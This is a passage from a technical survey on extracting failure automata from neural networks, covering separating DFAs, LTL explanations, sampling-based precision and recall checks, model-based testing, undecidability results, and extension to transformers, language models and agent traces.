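| r0 | empty or ends in b | r1 | r0 | no |
| r1 | ends in a | r1 | r0 | yes |

The exact failure automaton needs four states because it tracks both whether the string ends in "a" and whether "bb" has occurred. The smaller one tracks only whether the string ends in "a", which is the part that the reading procedure traced to the network.

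The drawback of the small automaton is that it accepts some words that are not failures. For instance, it accepts the word a, which P allows and the network is right to accept. Some of its classifications are also arbitrary. If the start state were r1 instead of r0, the automaton would accept the empty word and still classify every forbidden word correctly. A learner could return either version, so a reader should draw no conclusions from how the automaton treats allowed words.

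A nonempty separating automaton therefore does not by itself prove that the network violates P. One must first intersect it with "not P", the set of forbidden words. Here the intersection is the failure set, and its smallest DFA is the four-state automaton. If P is not regular, one can evaluate P on each word separately, as before. Proving a violation still requires a word on which the network has failed. The learner will normally have recorded such words, since it receives the answer "accept" only for real failures.

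The PAC guarantee still holds after this change. The equivalence test can draw words from D as usual and count a disagreement only if the word is forbidden. If the automaton passes, its intersection with "not P" differs from the failure set on a word drawn from D with probability at most ε, with the same confidence as before.

The two variants for delayed failures don't help in this example. Adding bba to any word makes it a failure, and adding bb makes it a correctly rejected word, so no failure is ever unavoidable. Like Kruger and colleagues, Yaacov and colleagues assume that a failing test still fails after every valid continuation, which lets them redirect every arrow leaving an accepting state back to that state. The running example breaks this assumption, but the definition of a failure explanation doesn't depend on it and carries over unchanged.

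A brief search found no study that learns a separating automaton for a network's failures. Most work on extracting automata from networks tries to reproduce the network's behaviour on all words. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017), for example, aims for a DFA that classifies sequences just as the network does, so the learner can't choose how to classify any word.

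### Finding the smallest separating automaton

Free words make learning harder. In an ordinary observation table, two rows are either equal or different, so it is clear which words share a state. Suppose one row reads 0, 0, another reads 0, 1, and a third has a 0 followed by a free cell. The third row is compatible with both of the others, which are incompatible with each other. The learner has to put the third row's word into one of two states, and a bad choice may require extra states later. Deciding whether a separating DFA with k states exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases.

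Laumen and colleagues nevertheless find the smallest one directly. Their learner stores all answers in a tree, where each node stands for a word. Two nodes must belong to different states if some continuation is known to give a failure after one and a pass after the other. The learner uses a constraint solver to check whether a DFA with n states, starting with n = 1, fits all the stored answers. If no such DFA exists, the learner increases n by one. Otherwise, it tests the DFA on the system and adds any mistake to the tree as a new answer. Since the learner increases n only after the solver has ruled out every smaller DFA, the first correct DFA it finds is also a smallest one.

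They repeated the unrestricted experiment on the 27 systems with both methods. The new learner returned automata with 2 to 6 states (median 3). It was faster than the other method on 26 systems, and on one the mean time dropped from over five hours to 75 seconds.

On the remaining system, it was slower and returned an automaton with six states where the older method had returned one with four, even though it is designed to find the smallest automaton. Laumen and colleagues explain that neither method can test an automaton perfectly, so a wrong automaton that is too small sometimes passes. The solver had ruled out every four-state automaton using tests run on the system, so the older method's automaton presumably misclassifies at least one of those tests.

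The same problem could affect the new learner's results. It always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its data, so when the test misses a mistake, the result will tend to have too few states. This may explain part of the drop in the median from four states to three. The comparison covers sizes and running times, but not how many further tests each automaton would classify correctly.

Learning a small automaton can also require many queries. Laumen and colleagues have no polynomial bound on the number of queries their learner needs, whereas L* has one. On a collection of 1,900 small random problems, their learner solved 1,805 within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for an earlier algorithm based on L*. The constraint solver took up most of the running time.

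### Formulas instead of automata

Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, argue that an automaton shows how to compute a language but not what the language is. Their tool, LEXR, describes it with a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) instead. LTL adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". X means "at the next position", F "at some position from here on", G "at every position from here on", and U "until". The failure set of the running example is

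F(b ∧ X b) ∧ F(G a).

In words, some b is immediately followed by another b, and from some position on, every symbol is a. If only forbidden words matter, F(G a) is enough.

LTL can't express every regular language. For example, it can't count modulo two, so no LTL formula describes Tomita's fifth grammar, which requires an even number of each symbol. A small DFA can recognize this language.

LEXR searches for the smallest formula that classifies a set of sample words correctly, then tests it on random words, using the same sample sizes as Bounded-L*. If the formula and the network disagree on a word, LEXR adds that word to the set and searches again. The user can restrict the search with a second formula, the *query*, so that LEXR describes only the words that satisfy the query and that the network accepts. If the query is "not P", these words are the failure set. However, LEXR does not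 build states that are each based on a real failure, so a formula that accepts some words does not by itself prove a violation.

Ghosh and Neider modified Mayr and Yovine's DFA learner to handle queries and compared it with LEXR, giving each 400 seconds per run. On a network trained to recognise balanced brackets, LEXR's formulas classified all test words correctly for nine of twelve queries. For the other three, LEXR always ran out of time, and its formulas classified only 54% of the words correctly on average. No formula had more than eight distinct subformulas, while the DFAs averaged at least 44 states for every query.

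This difference in size is doubtful evidence against automata. In another experiment, one query was the formula "false", which no word satisfies. The smallest correct DFA has one state and accepts nothing, and L* never builds more states than that DFA has. Yet for one network, the modified learner returned DFAs with 81 states on average, which classified only 45% of the test words correctly. It may have answered membership queries from the network alone and applied the formula only in the random test, so that the answers contradicted each other. Whatever the reason, a correct implementation would probably have produced much smaller DFAs for at least some queries.

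Some of the queries described real failures. Ghosh and Neider trained a network to recognise email addresses, reduced to four symbols: letter, digit, @ and dot. The network classified 99.97% of about 3,800 test words correctly, but LEXR found that it accepted some addresses that start with a digit and some that contain two @ signs, both against the rules. For the addresses starting with a digit, the formula required only a dot five places after the first symbol. Because it left out the digit, it has to be combined with the query to describe failures, as the two-state automaton does.

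The DFAs were more accurate than the formulas on these queries, but they had over 100 states on average. Ghosh and Neider consider the formulas more useful because a person can understand them at a glance. That is fair if the aim is only to notice that something is wrong, but the formulas were worse at predicting which invalid addresses the network accepts.

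## Checking the automaton against the network

A failure automaton predicts how the network will classify every word, so anyone who can run the network can test those predictions. Useful checks before relying on an interpretation of the automaton are measuring its precision and recall, testing long words that repeat its loops, and learning it again under different conditions.

### Precision: running accepted words

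The PAC guarantee gives only a loose bound on precision when failures are rare. Running the network on a sample of words the automaton accepts measures precision directly, and the automaton can generate as many of these words as needed.

The sample should give every accepted word of a chosen length the same chance. A walk through the diagram that picks at random among the symbols that can still lead to acceptance does not do this. In the running example, the accepted words of length four are abba, bbaa and bbba. The walk would pick "a" as the first symbol half of the time, and only abba starts with "a", so abba would come up twice as often as either of the others.

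Counting continuations removes this bias. Let N(q, k) be the number of words of length k that lead from state q to an accepting state. N(q, 0) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 otherwise. For larger k, N(q, k) is the sum of N(q′, k − 1) over all symbols, where q′ is the state that the symbol leads to from q.

| Symbols left | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
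| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

To draw a word, one starts in q0 and chooses each symbol with probability proportional to the number of accepted continuations of the remaining length from the state it leads to. With four symbols to go, a leads to q0, which has one continuation of length three, and b leads to q1, which has two. The first symbol is therefore a with probability 1/3, and each of the three words is equally likely. The table grows by one row per symbol, so the method is just as easy for length 20, where the automaton accepts 513,342 words.

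Suppose the network fails on all of 300 words drawn in this way. If the precision at this length were p, the probability of this result would be p³⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.99. We can therefore be 95% confident that the precision is at least about 99%. One false alarm among the 300 would lower this bound to about 98.4%.

The bound holds only for the length tested. If the network makes its mistake only on words of up to 30 symbols, all 300 words of length 20 will be real failures, but none of the words of length 40 will be, so it is best to test several lengths. Allowing each length a 0.5% risk of error gives 95% confidence about ten lengths at once, but raises the sample to 528 words per length.

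Sampling accepted words uniformly can also miss unusual paths. In about 0.5% of the accepted words of length 20, the first "bb" comes immediately before the final a. A sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of containing none of them, so anyone who cares about late violations should draw some of these words separately.

An even sample also differs from the words the network will receive in use. To measure precision under the sampling distribution D, one can draw words from D and keep those the automaton accepts. If it accepts 0.8% of them, collecting 300 takes about 37,500 draws, but the network needs to run only on the 300 that are kept. For a separating automaton, one should keep only the accepted words that the requirement forbids.

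### Recall: failures from another source

Recall is harder to measure, because the automaton can't generate the failures it misses. The learner's witnesses don't include any missed failures either, because the automaton accepts every witness by construction.

The failures have to come from another source, such as user complaints, old test logs or a different search program. One option is fuzzing, which repeatedly alters existing inputs and checks for errors. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) compares fuzzing with tests derived from a learned model, and also combines the two, using programs from a public verification challenge. For one group of problems, the fuzzer independently confirmed the learning results.

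To test a network, one can slightly alter valid words and keep the results that the network accepts but the requirement forbids. Weiss and colleagues made invalid training words in a similar way, by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters of valid ones. A network is much more likely to wrongly accept invalid words made this way than random strings, most of which look nothing like a valid input.

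If the automaton accepts all 59 of 59 failures from such a source, recall is at least 95% with 95% confidence, provided that the failures are independent draws. Fuzzers often produce many variants of the same word, and 50 variants of one failure provide little more evidence than the original. The bound also applies only to the kinds of failure that the other method finds.

Measuring recall under D itself takes many runs of the network when failures are rare. If one word in 1,000 is a failure, collecting 59 failures takes about 59,000 runs, whereas measuring precision takes a few hundred.

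The learner can also use a failure that the automaton rejects as a counterexample. The new automaton then accepts that failure by construction, so the next check needs failures that were held back from the learner.

### Loops: going beyond familiar lengths

Each loop predicts failures on arbitrarily long words, but the learner may have tested only a few short ones. The check should therefore repeat the loop enough times to make the word much longer than any in the observation table and any that D normally produces.

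Doubling the number of repetitions reaches long words quickly. For example, on the family bbbⁿa, the network that makes its mistake only on words of up to 30 symbols fails for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 but is right for n = 32. Testing 24, 28, 26 and 27 then shows that the failures stop after n = 27. This search assumes that the behavior changes only once. The tests should also include a few odd values of n, because the powers of two after 1 are all even and could miss an alternating pattern.

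Experiments have not established a general rule for how many repetitions of an automaton's loop can be trusted to match the network. Weiss and colleagues learned automata from networks trained on random regular languages with ten-state DFAs. For one type of network, the automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random words on average, even at length 1,000. But random words rarely repeat the same loop hundreds of times. In other experiments, described below, networks generalised very accurately to words up to the longest training length but made mistakes on longer ones.

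### Other seeds and other distributions

Mayr and colleagues' network for Dyck-2, a language of nested round and square brackets, misclassified 177 of its 50,000 validation words. When they checked the network with the direct method, runs with the same settings gave different results. They did five runs for each of three values of ε, with δ = 0.005 and a limit of 300 seconds.

| ε | Fastest run (s) | Slowest run (s) | Mean (s) | Mean size of last sample |
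|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.004 | 122 | 24 | 1,504 |
| 0.0005 | 55 | 300 | 216 | 16,604 |
| 0.00005 | 0.7 | 324 | 158 | 166,040 |

According to the paper's text, at least three runs finished in time for each setting, and "one was able to find" the violation. This could mean exactly one run per setting or at least one. The table suggests that the number differs between settings.

For ε = 0.005, the running times suggest that only one of the five runs found the violation. The average sample size is consistent with this if four runs stopped after 1,476 words and one went a round further and drew 1,615. The same implementation used 1,476 words when it found nothing wrong with the simpler Dyck-1 network.

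For ε = 0.0005, the fastest run took 55 seconds. Judging by the Dyck-1 network, a run that finds no failures should take less than a tenth of a second, so every run that finished had probably found some. For ε = 0.00005, the fastest run took about as long as drawing a single sample, so it probably found no failures. The average sample size is too large for every run to have stopped after one sample, so at least one other run must have found failures. In both settings, the average is consistent with three finished runs but not with four or five.

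The fast run at ε = 0.00005 apparently drew about 148,000 words without finding a failure, whereas a run at ε = 0.005 found one among about 1,500. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this if both runs used the same network and D, so something else may have differed between them.

A failure found in any run is conclusive, whatever the other runs returned. But five runs are no better at finding a first failure than one run with a sample five times as large. New seeds are more useful once several runs have returned nonempty automata, because an exact algorithm can compare two of these and return the shortest word on which they disagree. Running the network once on that word shows whether it is a failure, and therefore which automaton is wrong about it. This often takes less computation than another random test, and it checks a part of the description that is in doubt.

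Two automata can also agree because their runs rarely tested the same kinds of words. If D almost never produces long words or a certain symbol, a new seed will not change that. Some runs should therefore use a different D, for instance with longer words, different symbol frequencies or altered real inputs. Runs with different distributions can return very different automata that all meet their guarantees.

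### Using the network's internal states

Random testing ignores how the network arrives at its answers. Weiss and colleagues use the vector that a recurrent network updates after each symbol to search for words on which the network and a learned automaton disagree. They divide the space of all possible vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. The search compares this rough automaton with the one that L* has proposed:

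1. At first there is only one region, which contains every vector.
2. The search explores words in order of length and follows each one in both automata. It records which L* state goes with which region.
3. If the network classifies a word differently from the L* automaton, that word is a counterexample, and L* continues with it.
4. If two words lead to the same region but to different L* states, some continuation must separate those states. The search adds this continuation to both words and runs the network on the results. If the L* automaton is wrong about one of them, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the search splits it so that the two vectors no longer lie together.
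5. After each split, the exploration starts again. It ends when it finds no more conflicts.

L* receives only counterexamples that have been confirmed by running the network. Because it also proposes only minimal automata, every separate state in the result is justified by a concrete input. An automaton with 100 states therefore reflects complexity in the network's behaviour rather than a poor division into regions. Some of its transitions may still be wrong, and its loops need testing.

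When the search ends without a conflict, the L* automaton may still not match the network. Weiss and colleagues point out that the L* automaton and the rough automaton can agree while both differ from the network. This is a particular risk at the beginning, when the regions are very large. They therefore start the search with one accepted and one rejected word, and make the first split much finer than the later ones. Even so, in one of 54 experiments on random languages, the search accepted a two-state automaton that fitted the network badly. In 36 of the 54, it recovered exactly the language the network was meant to learn.

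#### The errors it found

Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one it had been given.

The same run did not produce a usable automaton. After 178 seconds, L* proposed one with 134 states, but it classified the training words little better than chance, and the next attempt to improve it timed out. In this case, the search was useful for the individual failures it found.

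In another experiment, networks learned to recognise balanced parentheses with letters in between. One classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly, but the search found an unbalanced word that the network accepted. Most of the earlier counterexamples had each extended L*'s automaton by one level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. With random sampling, L* reached only depth two in 400 seconds.

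The random sampler was a weak baseline in this experiment. It drew symbols uniformly from 26 letters and two parentheses, and such words are rarely balanced. A sampler that altered balanced words, as Weiss and colleagues did to make their training data, would probably have done better.

#### What it needs

This search needs access to the network's vectors, so it can't treat the network as a black box. Weiss and colleagues used it to learn the network's own language C. For the failure set C ∖ P, two words can lead to the same vector even though the requirement allows one and forbids the other. If P is a DFA, the search could divide up pairs of a vector and a state of P, but this isn't possible if P is only a program that returns yes or no, because it provides no such state. The choice of regions could also be improved, and Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud separate them with hyperplanes, the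 higher-dimensional equivalent of straight lines.

### Using the automaton to choose the tests

Software testers have long derived tests from a model of the program. If somebody knows that the target has a DFA with at most m states, a finite set of such tests can even prove a learned automaton correct. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes the W-method, which builds each test word from four parts:

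- a word that leads to some state of the learned automaton;
- one further symbol;
- any word of up to m − k symbols, where k is the number of states in the learned automaton;
- an ending from a set that distinguishes every pair of states.

The columns of the observation table provide suitable endings. In the running example these are λ, a and ba. With four states and two symbols, the method needs 24 tests for m = 4, 3,048 for m = 10 and about 3.1 million for m = 20. For a recurrent network, m is usually unknown and may not exist.

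The random-W method is a version that needs less computation but provides no proof. Each test goes to a state already in the automaton, continues with random symbols and adds one of the distinguishing endings. This method deliberately visits states that uniformly random words may rarely reach. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used such tests to learn automata from networks without looking at the networks' internal vectors.

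#### Automata that had passed other tests

Muškardin's thesis compares three ways of finding counterexamples on networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars. All the networks classified their training and validation words perfectly. Each learning run had 500 seconds, and the table gives the number of states in the final automaton.

| Grammar | Internal states | Random words | Tests guided by the automaton |
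|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

On six of the seven networks, the guided tests led to a larger automaton than random words did. Since L* adds states only when the network's answers require them, these networks must behave in more complicated ways than the smaller automata describe. But the table gives only one representative run per experiment, so it does not show how often guided tests would show an automaton to be wrong in general.

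Muškardin also searched for counterexamples to finished automata. For balanced parentheses, he first learned an automaton using random words, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The random-W method then found six counterexamples, each after 15 to 354 tests (166 on average). A second method, which is biased toward symbols that change the automaton's state, needed 1 to 14 tests. This bias suits the language because only parentheses should change the state.

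All twelve words are correctly balanced and at least three levels deep. The learner had learned about words with only two levels from the random tests, so the automaton was probably wrong about the deeper ones and the network right. Because a counterexample can be an error in the automaton rather than the network, anyone who uses guided tests to look for network failures still has to evaluate the requirement on each word they find.

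The counterexamples did reveal errors in the network for Tomita's third grammar. Both methods quickly found the grammar's five-state automaton. Random testing then needed 33,929 words to find a disagreement with the network, while the random-W method needed 1,428. Each later counterexample took the random-W method at most 124 tests, compared with more than 20,000 for random testing. Random testing stopped with a 46-state automaton, although in the table above it stopped with five states for the same grammar. The settings may have differed, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely on a single run.

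#### Larger is not always better

Muškardin uses the number of states as a measure of accuracy, because every counterexample adds at least one state. This can show that a smaller automaton is incomplete, but not which automaton makes fewer mistakes on typical words, especially if learning stopped at a time limit. The email automaton of Weiss and colleagues had 134 states but was nearly useless on the training words.

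Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, report the opposite case from a competition they won. An 18-state automaton mislabelled only 0.0002% of the competition's hidden test words. Stronger testing still found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. The 18-state version is probably the better summary of typical behaviour, but an engineer who fears deliberate attacks would be more interested in the counterexamples.

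#### Keeping the PAC guarantee

Guided tests do not give a PAC guarantee, because they choose words differently for each new automaton. Muškardin argues that guided tests are preferable when nobody knows how the system will be used, since a guarantee for the wrong distribution can create a false sense of security.

The learner can also combine guided tests with random sampling. Once the guided tests stop finding counterexamples, it draws a fresh sample from a fixed distribution D, of the size Angluin's formula requires. If this sample contains no counterexample, the usual guarantee holds, because Angluin's argument does not depend on how the learner found earlier counterexamples.

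Guided tests are of little use before the first failure is found. An empty failure automaton has only one state, so the tests can only start from the beginning of the word. If P is a DFA, the tests can use its states instead and start from words that have just broken the requirement.

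## When no small automaton fits the failures

Better tests can improve a failure automaton only if some automaton of manageable size fits the failures. In the running example, an automaton with four states describes infinitely many failures. Other failure sets need thousands of states, and some have no finite automaton.

### Counting and nesting

Suppose the requirement allows only words with no more a's than b's, and a badly trained network accepts everything. The failures are then the words with more a's than b's. This set is not regular, for the same reason as the earlier example of a's followed by equally many b's. If i is smaller than j, then aʲ followed by i b's is a failure, but aⁱ followed by i b's is not, so a correct DFA would need a different state after each of the words λ, a, aa and so on.

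This argument is a case of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, on which L* is based. Two words are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives two words that are both in the language or both outside it. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) presents the theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent words, and these classes are the states of its smallest DFA.

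Nesting can need even more states than counting. A DFA that checks round brackets to a depth of 10, and treats anything deeper as an error, needs 12 states: one for each depth from 0 to 10 and a dead state. With both round and square brackets, its state must also record which kind is open at each level. This takes 2,048 states, and each further level doubles the number.

Yaacov and colleagues write that real bugs often involve counting or complicated dependencies between data, and they accept that their automata only approximate such bugs. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) write that classical automata learning cannot capture behaviour such as version histories and counts of requests. They use a learned automaton as the starting point for training a continuous model, which then learns two to five times faster than a model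 started from random weights. But the trained model is again a set of matrices, which nobody can read as a diagram.

### What the learner returns instead

For "more a's than b's", every automaton that L* proposes is a counter with a limited range. Its state is the number of a's minus the number of b's, and it accepts if this difference is above 0. An a at the top of the range leaves the state unchanged, as does a b at the bottom.

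Suppose learning stops at a limit of ten states, with a counter that ranges from −4 to 5. The automaton wrongly rejects aaaaaabbbbb, because the sixth a has no effect and the five b's bring the counter back to 0. It also wrongly accepts bbbbbaaaaa, because the fifth b has no effect. It is right about every word of fewer than ten symbols. For words of length 20, one can count the mistakes exactly.

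| States | Range | Wrong among 1,048,576 words | Share | Chance that 1,000 random words reveal no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 to 5 | 27,895 | 2.7% | almost 0 |
| 12 | −5 to 6 | 7,547 | 0.72% | 0.07% |
| 14 | −6 to 7 | 1,562 | 0.15% | 23% |
| 16 | −7 to 8 | 232 | 0.02% | 80% |

With a limit of ten states, the last test would almost certainly fail, and the user would get the automaton with only the weaker error bound. With a higher limit, the learner would probably stop at around 14 or 16 states and pass. So passing the test does not show that the failure set is regular. On much longer random words, all of these automata would be wrong almost half the time, because the true difference usually leaves the range that the counter can track.

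Repeating the automaton's loops reveals only some of its mistakes. The ten-state automaton accepts b⁴bⁿa⁵ for every n, but only n = 0 gives a failure, so running the network once with n = 1 exposes the error. At the top of the range, the loop only adds a's, which makes a failure more certain. The mistakes there are failures that the automaton rejects, such as a⁶b⁵, so testing the words it accepts cannot find them.

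### A few exceptions

Even if a failure set is regular and follows a simple rule, a few exceptions can make its smallest DFA much larger. The table shows what happens to the running example if the network gets some of its former failures right.

| Failures | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|
| Words that contain "bb" and end in a | 4 |
| The same, except bba | 7 |
| The same, except one word of 20 symbols | 24 |
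| The same, but only up to 30 symbols | 113 |

To treat bba differently from every other word, the DFA needs separate states for λ, b and bb, because after each of these the word could still turn out to be bba. After bba it can continue from q2, which gives the right answer for every continuation. In general, an exception with ℓ symbols adds ℓ states to this DFA. Ten exceptions of 20 symbols can add more than 100 states, although some of them may share states. The limit of 30 symbols requires many states because the DFA has to count. It needs 28 copies of each of the four states, plus a dead state.

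The learner will usually miss a single 20-symbol exception, since a uniformly random word of that length matches it about once in a million draws. It then returns the four-state automaton, which is the more useful description. If exceptions are common but follow no pattern, each one that L* encounters can add states that serve no other purpose, because L* has to fit every answer in its table. It may then be better to keep an earlier, smaller automaton and list the known exceptions next to it.

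### What no algorithm can decide

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows that algorithms can do little in general to find the exact failure automaton, or even to confirm that a given one is exact. The paper studies recurrent networks that work as language models. After each symbol, such a network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol and to the end of the word. A word's value is the product of the probabilities assigned to its symbols and to its end. The words whose value reaches a chosen cut-off form a language, which plays the role of C.

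For networks that calculate with exact fractions and use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, they prove that no algorithm can always decide

- whether the network gives every word the same value as a given probabilistic automaton;
- how far apart the network and the automaton are, whatever measure of distance one chooses;
- whether a given DFA accepts any word in the network's cut-off language.

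If the DFA accepts the forbidden words, the last of these is whether failures exist. Bollig's theorem, described earlier, gives the same answer.

The proof of the first result uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. A recurrent network can simulate any program by storing the program's memory in the digits of fractions, with one unit that changes from 0 to 1 when the program stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera use an alphabet with the single symbol a and build the network so that "a" and "end of word" each have probability ½ until that unit changes. If the program never stops, the network gives the word with n a's the value 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for every n, as a one-state probabilistic automaton does. If the program stops, the values eventually differ. An algorithm that could decide whether the network and the automaton give every word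 the same value would therefore solve the halting problem.

Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether one can decide if a network's cut-off language equals the language of a given DFA. The answer seems to be no, because their proof of the third result also shows that one cannot decide whether the cut-off language is empty, and it is empty exactly when it equals the language of the one-state DFA that accepts nothing. If so, even if someone found the exact failure automaton, no general method could confirm it.

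Knowing that the training data came from a regular language doesn't help either, because a network can generalise well from such data without its own language being regular, as Marzouk (2020) points out in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*.

A network on a real computer has finitely many internal states, so its failure set is regular whenever the requirement is regular. But the DFA could have as many states as the network has possible vectors, which would be too many for any computer to store.

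### What a limit on length makes possible

If only words up to a certain length matter, one can run the network on all of them. Over {a, b}, there are 2,097,151 words of up to 20 symbols. At 3,100 words per second, roughly the speed of the random sampler in the study by Khmelnitsky and colleagues, checking them all takes about 11 minutes and finds every failure among them. But there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ DNA sequences of 50 letters, and checking them all would take 40 trillion years even at a billion per second.

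Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that comparing a network with a probabilistic automaton up to a length limit is EXP-hard, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The result is mostly about very long words. Their proof uses an alphabet with a single symbol, so there is only one word of each length, and the difficulty comes from the length limit, which can be enormous even though it takes few digits to write down.

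They also have a positive result that needs no limit on length. Suppose the network is consistent, meaning that its values for all words add up to 1. One can then decide whether the network and a consistent probabilistic automaton differ by more than some number c on any word:

1. List the words one after another and compare the two values of each.
2. If they differ by more than c, stop and answer yes.
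3. If the listed words have a total value of at least 1 − c in both models, stop and answer no. The words that remain have a total value of at most c in each model, so none of them can differ by more than c.

The list can be very long. Even with a limit on length, the problem is NP-hard, including for networks with limited precision. However, the proof uses a trivial network that gives all words of the same length the same value. The difficulty comes from the probabilistic automaton, so the result does not show that comparing a network with a DFA is just as hard. No algorithm can decide for every ReLU network whether it is consistent, so it can also be hard to know whether the method applies.

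The Hadoop classifier calls a log normal if the log's estimated probability exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷. If these estimates add up to 1 over all logs, at most 5 million logs can exceed the cut-off. The failure set is then finite, and one could in principle list it. A failure automaton with a loop on an accepting path would be wrong about every log that repeats the loop enough times, even if it did well on the random test.

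### Automata for transformers

Nearly all the networks discussed so far are recurrent, while today's large language models are mostly transformers. At each position, a transformer combines information from many positions in the input, instead of passing a single vector from symbol to symbol. This difference does not affect Bounded-L*, which uses only the network's outputs, but methods that divide up a recurrent network's vectors cannot be applied directly to transformers.

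*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) works around this problem by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracting a DFA from that network. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the DFA then describes the recurrent network, which may differ from the transformer. It instead learns Moore machines, which are like DFAs but can give more than two different outputs, from the transformer itself. Both papers deal with transformers trained on formal languages, a far smaller problem than extracting an automaton from a general-purpose language model. A brief search found no newer extraction method for transformers.

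Theoretical work suggests that the automata can get very large. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers with fixed precision, each of which has an equivalent LTL formula and therefore an equivalent DFA. But for some families of languages, the smallest DFA is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. This means growth like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits when n = 10. For some families, recurrent networks also have to be exponentially larger than the transformer.

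Whether such a transformer accepts any word at all is decidable, unlike the same question for recurrent networks with exact numbers. But the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size. Even so, a trained transformer may well have a simple failure set.

The translation into LTL can also reveal errors in a learned automaton, because LTL can't count modulo two. If the requirement is also an LTL formula, then as any loop is repeated more times, a fixed-precision transformer must eventually either fail at every further repetition or stop failing for good. A learned automaton that predicts failure for every even number of repetitions and no odd number must therefore be wrong at some length.

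According to *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), a transformer can simulate any language model based on a partially ordered DFA, which never returns to a state after leaving it. The DFA in the running example is not partially ordered, since it can move back and forth between q2 and q3.

Transformers can do more if they write intermediate text before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can then recognise any regular language by writing one token for each step of the automaton and one more for the answer. It can also simulate a Turing machine, a model of a general computer, for a limited number of steps. So when a model reasons in writing, its failures can depend on the input in more complicated ways than when it answers at once.

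### Language models as black boxes

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary contains many thousands of them. The observation table needs a row for every combination of state and token. With 50,000 tokens instead of two symbols, the running example's table would grow from 27 cells to 600,003. At one second per query, filling the cells one after another would take about a week. Most rows would also represent nonsense, because few arbitrary token sequences form a sensible prompt. In practice, one would have to define a small alphabet of prompt fragments and accept that the automaton describes only prompts built from them.

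The answers can also vary between runs. Taking the majority result of several runs on each prompt takes more computation and still leaves errors. Suppose a model fails in 30% of runs on each of the 19 words in the earlier table. If each entry records the majority result of 11 runs, about 8% of the words will be recorded as failures. One or two of the 19 entries would be wrong, and one wrong entry is enough to create a state that should not exist. It is safer to count a prompt as a failure if the model fails on it at least once. A 0 in the table may then mean only that the failure did not occur in these runs.

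The requirement is often the hardest part. A language model's output is text, so the answer has to be checked against the requirement together with the prompt. For some requirements, no program can do this reliably. If the model writes programs that must always stop, checking an answer means solving the halting problem. Other requirements, such as that advice must not be harmful, have no precise definition that a program could check.

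Another language model can act as the judge, but the table then records its judgments, which may be wrong. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of acceptable answers as failures, a table with 600,000 entries could contain about 6,000 false failures. A single false entry can produce an accepting state, so a nonempty automaton would no longer prove that the model has failed unless a person confirmed at least one witness.

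### Automata from the traces of agents

One can avoid these queries by learning from records of a model's past behavior. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues did this in *Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026) for agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools. They used twelve public collections of traces, or records of agent runs. They reduced each message in a trace to one symbol for its kind of activity, such as "search" or "edit", which gave alphabets of only 6 to 42 symbols.

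The construction has three steps.

1. Put all the traces into a tree, with one node for every beginning of a trace.
2. Merge all nodes that the same activity leads to. In the trace user, search, edit, search, execute, the two "search" nodes become one state, which creates a loop between "search" and "edit".
3. Remove any transition that occurred only once in the data, unless it is the only way to continue from its state.

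The resulting automaton has one state for each activity plus a start state, between 7 and 43 in total, and is essentially a table of which activity has directly followed which. Its small size comes from the merging rule and does not show that agents behave simply. An older algorithm that merges far more cautiously produced up to 63,897 states on the same kind of data.

The construction uses only positive examples, which are traces that really occurred, from both successful and failed runs. Every state of the automaton is accepting, so acceptance doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. When Cho and colleagues tried to predict failures from how much of a trace the automaton could follow, they did no better than chance.

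#### Predicting failures

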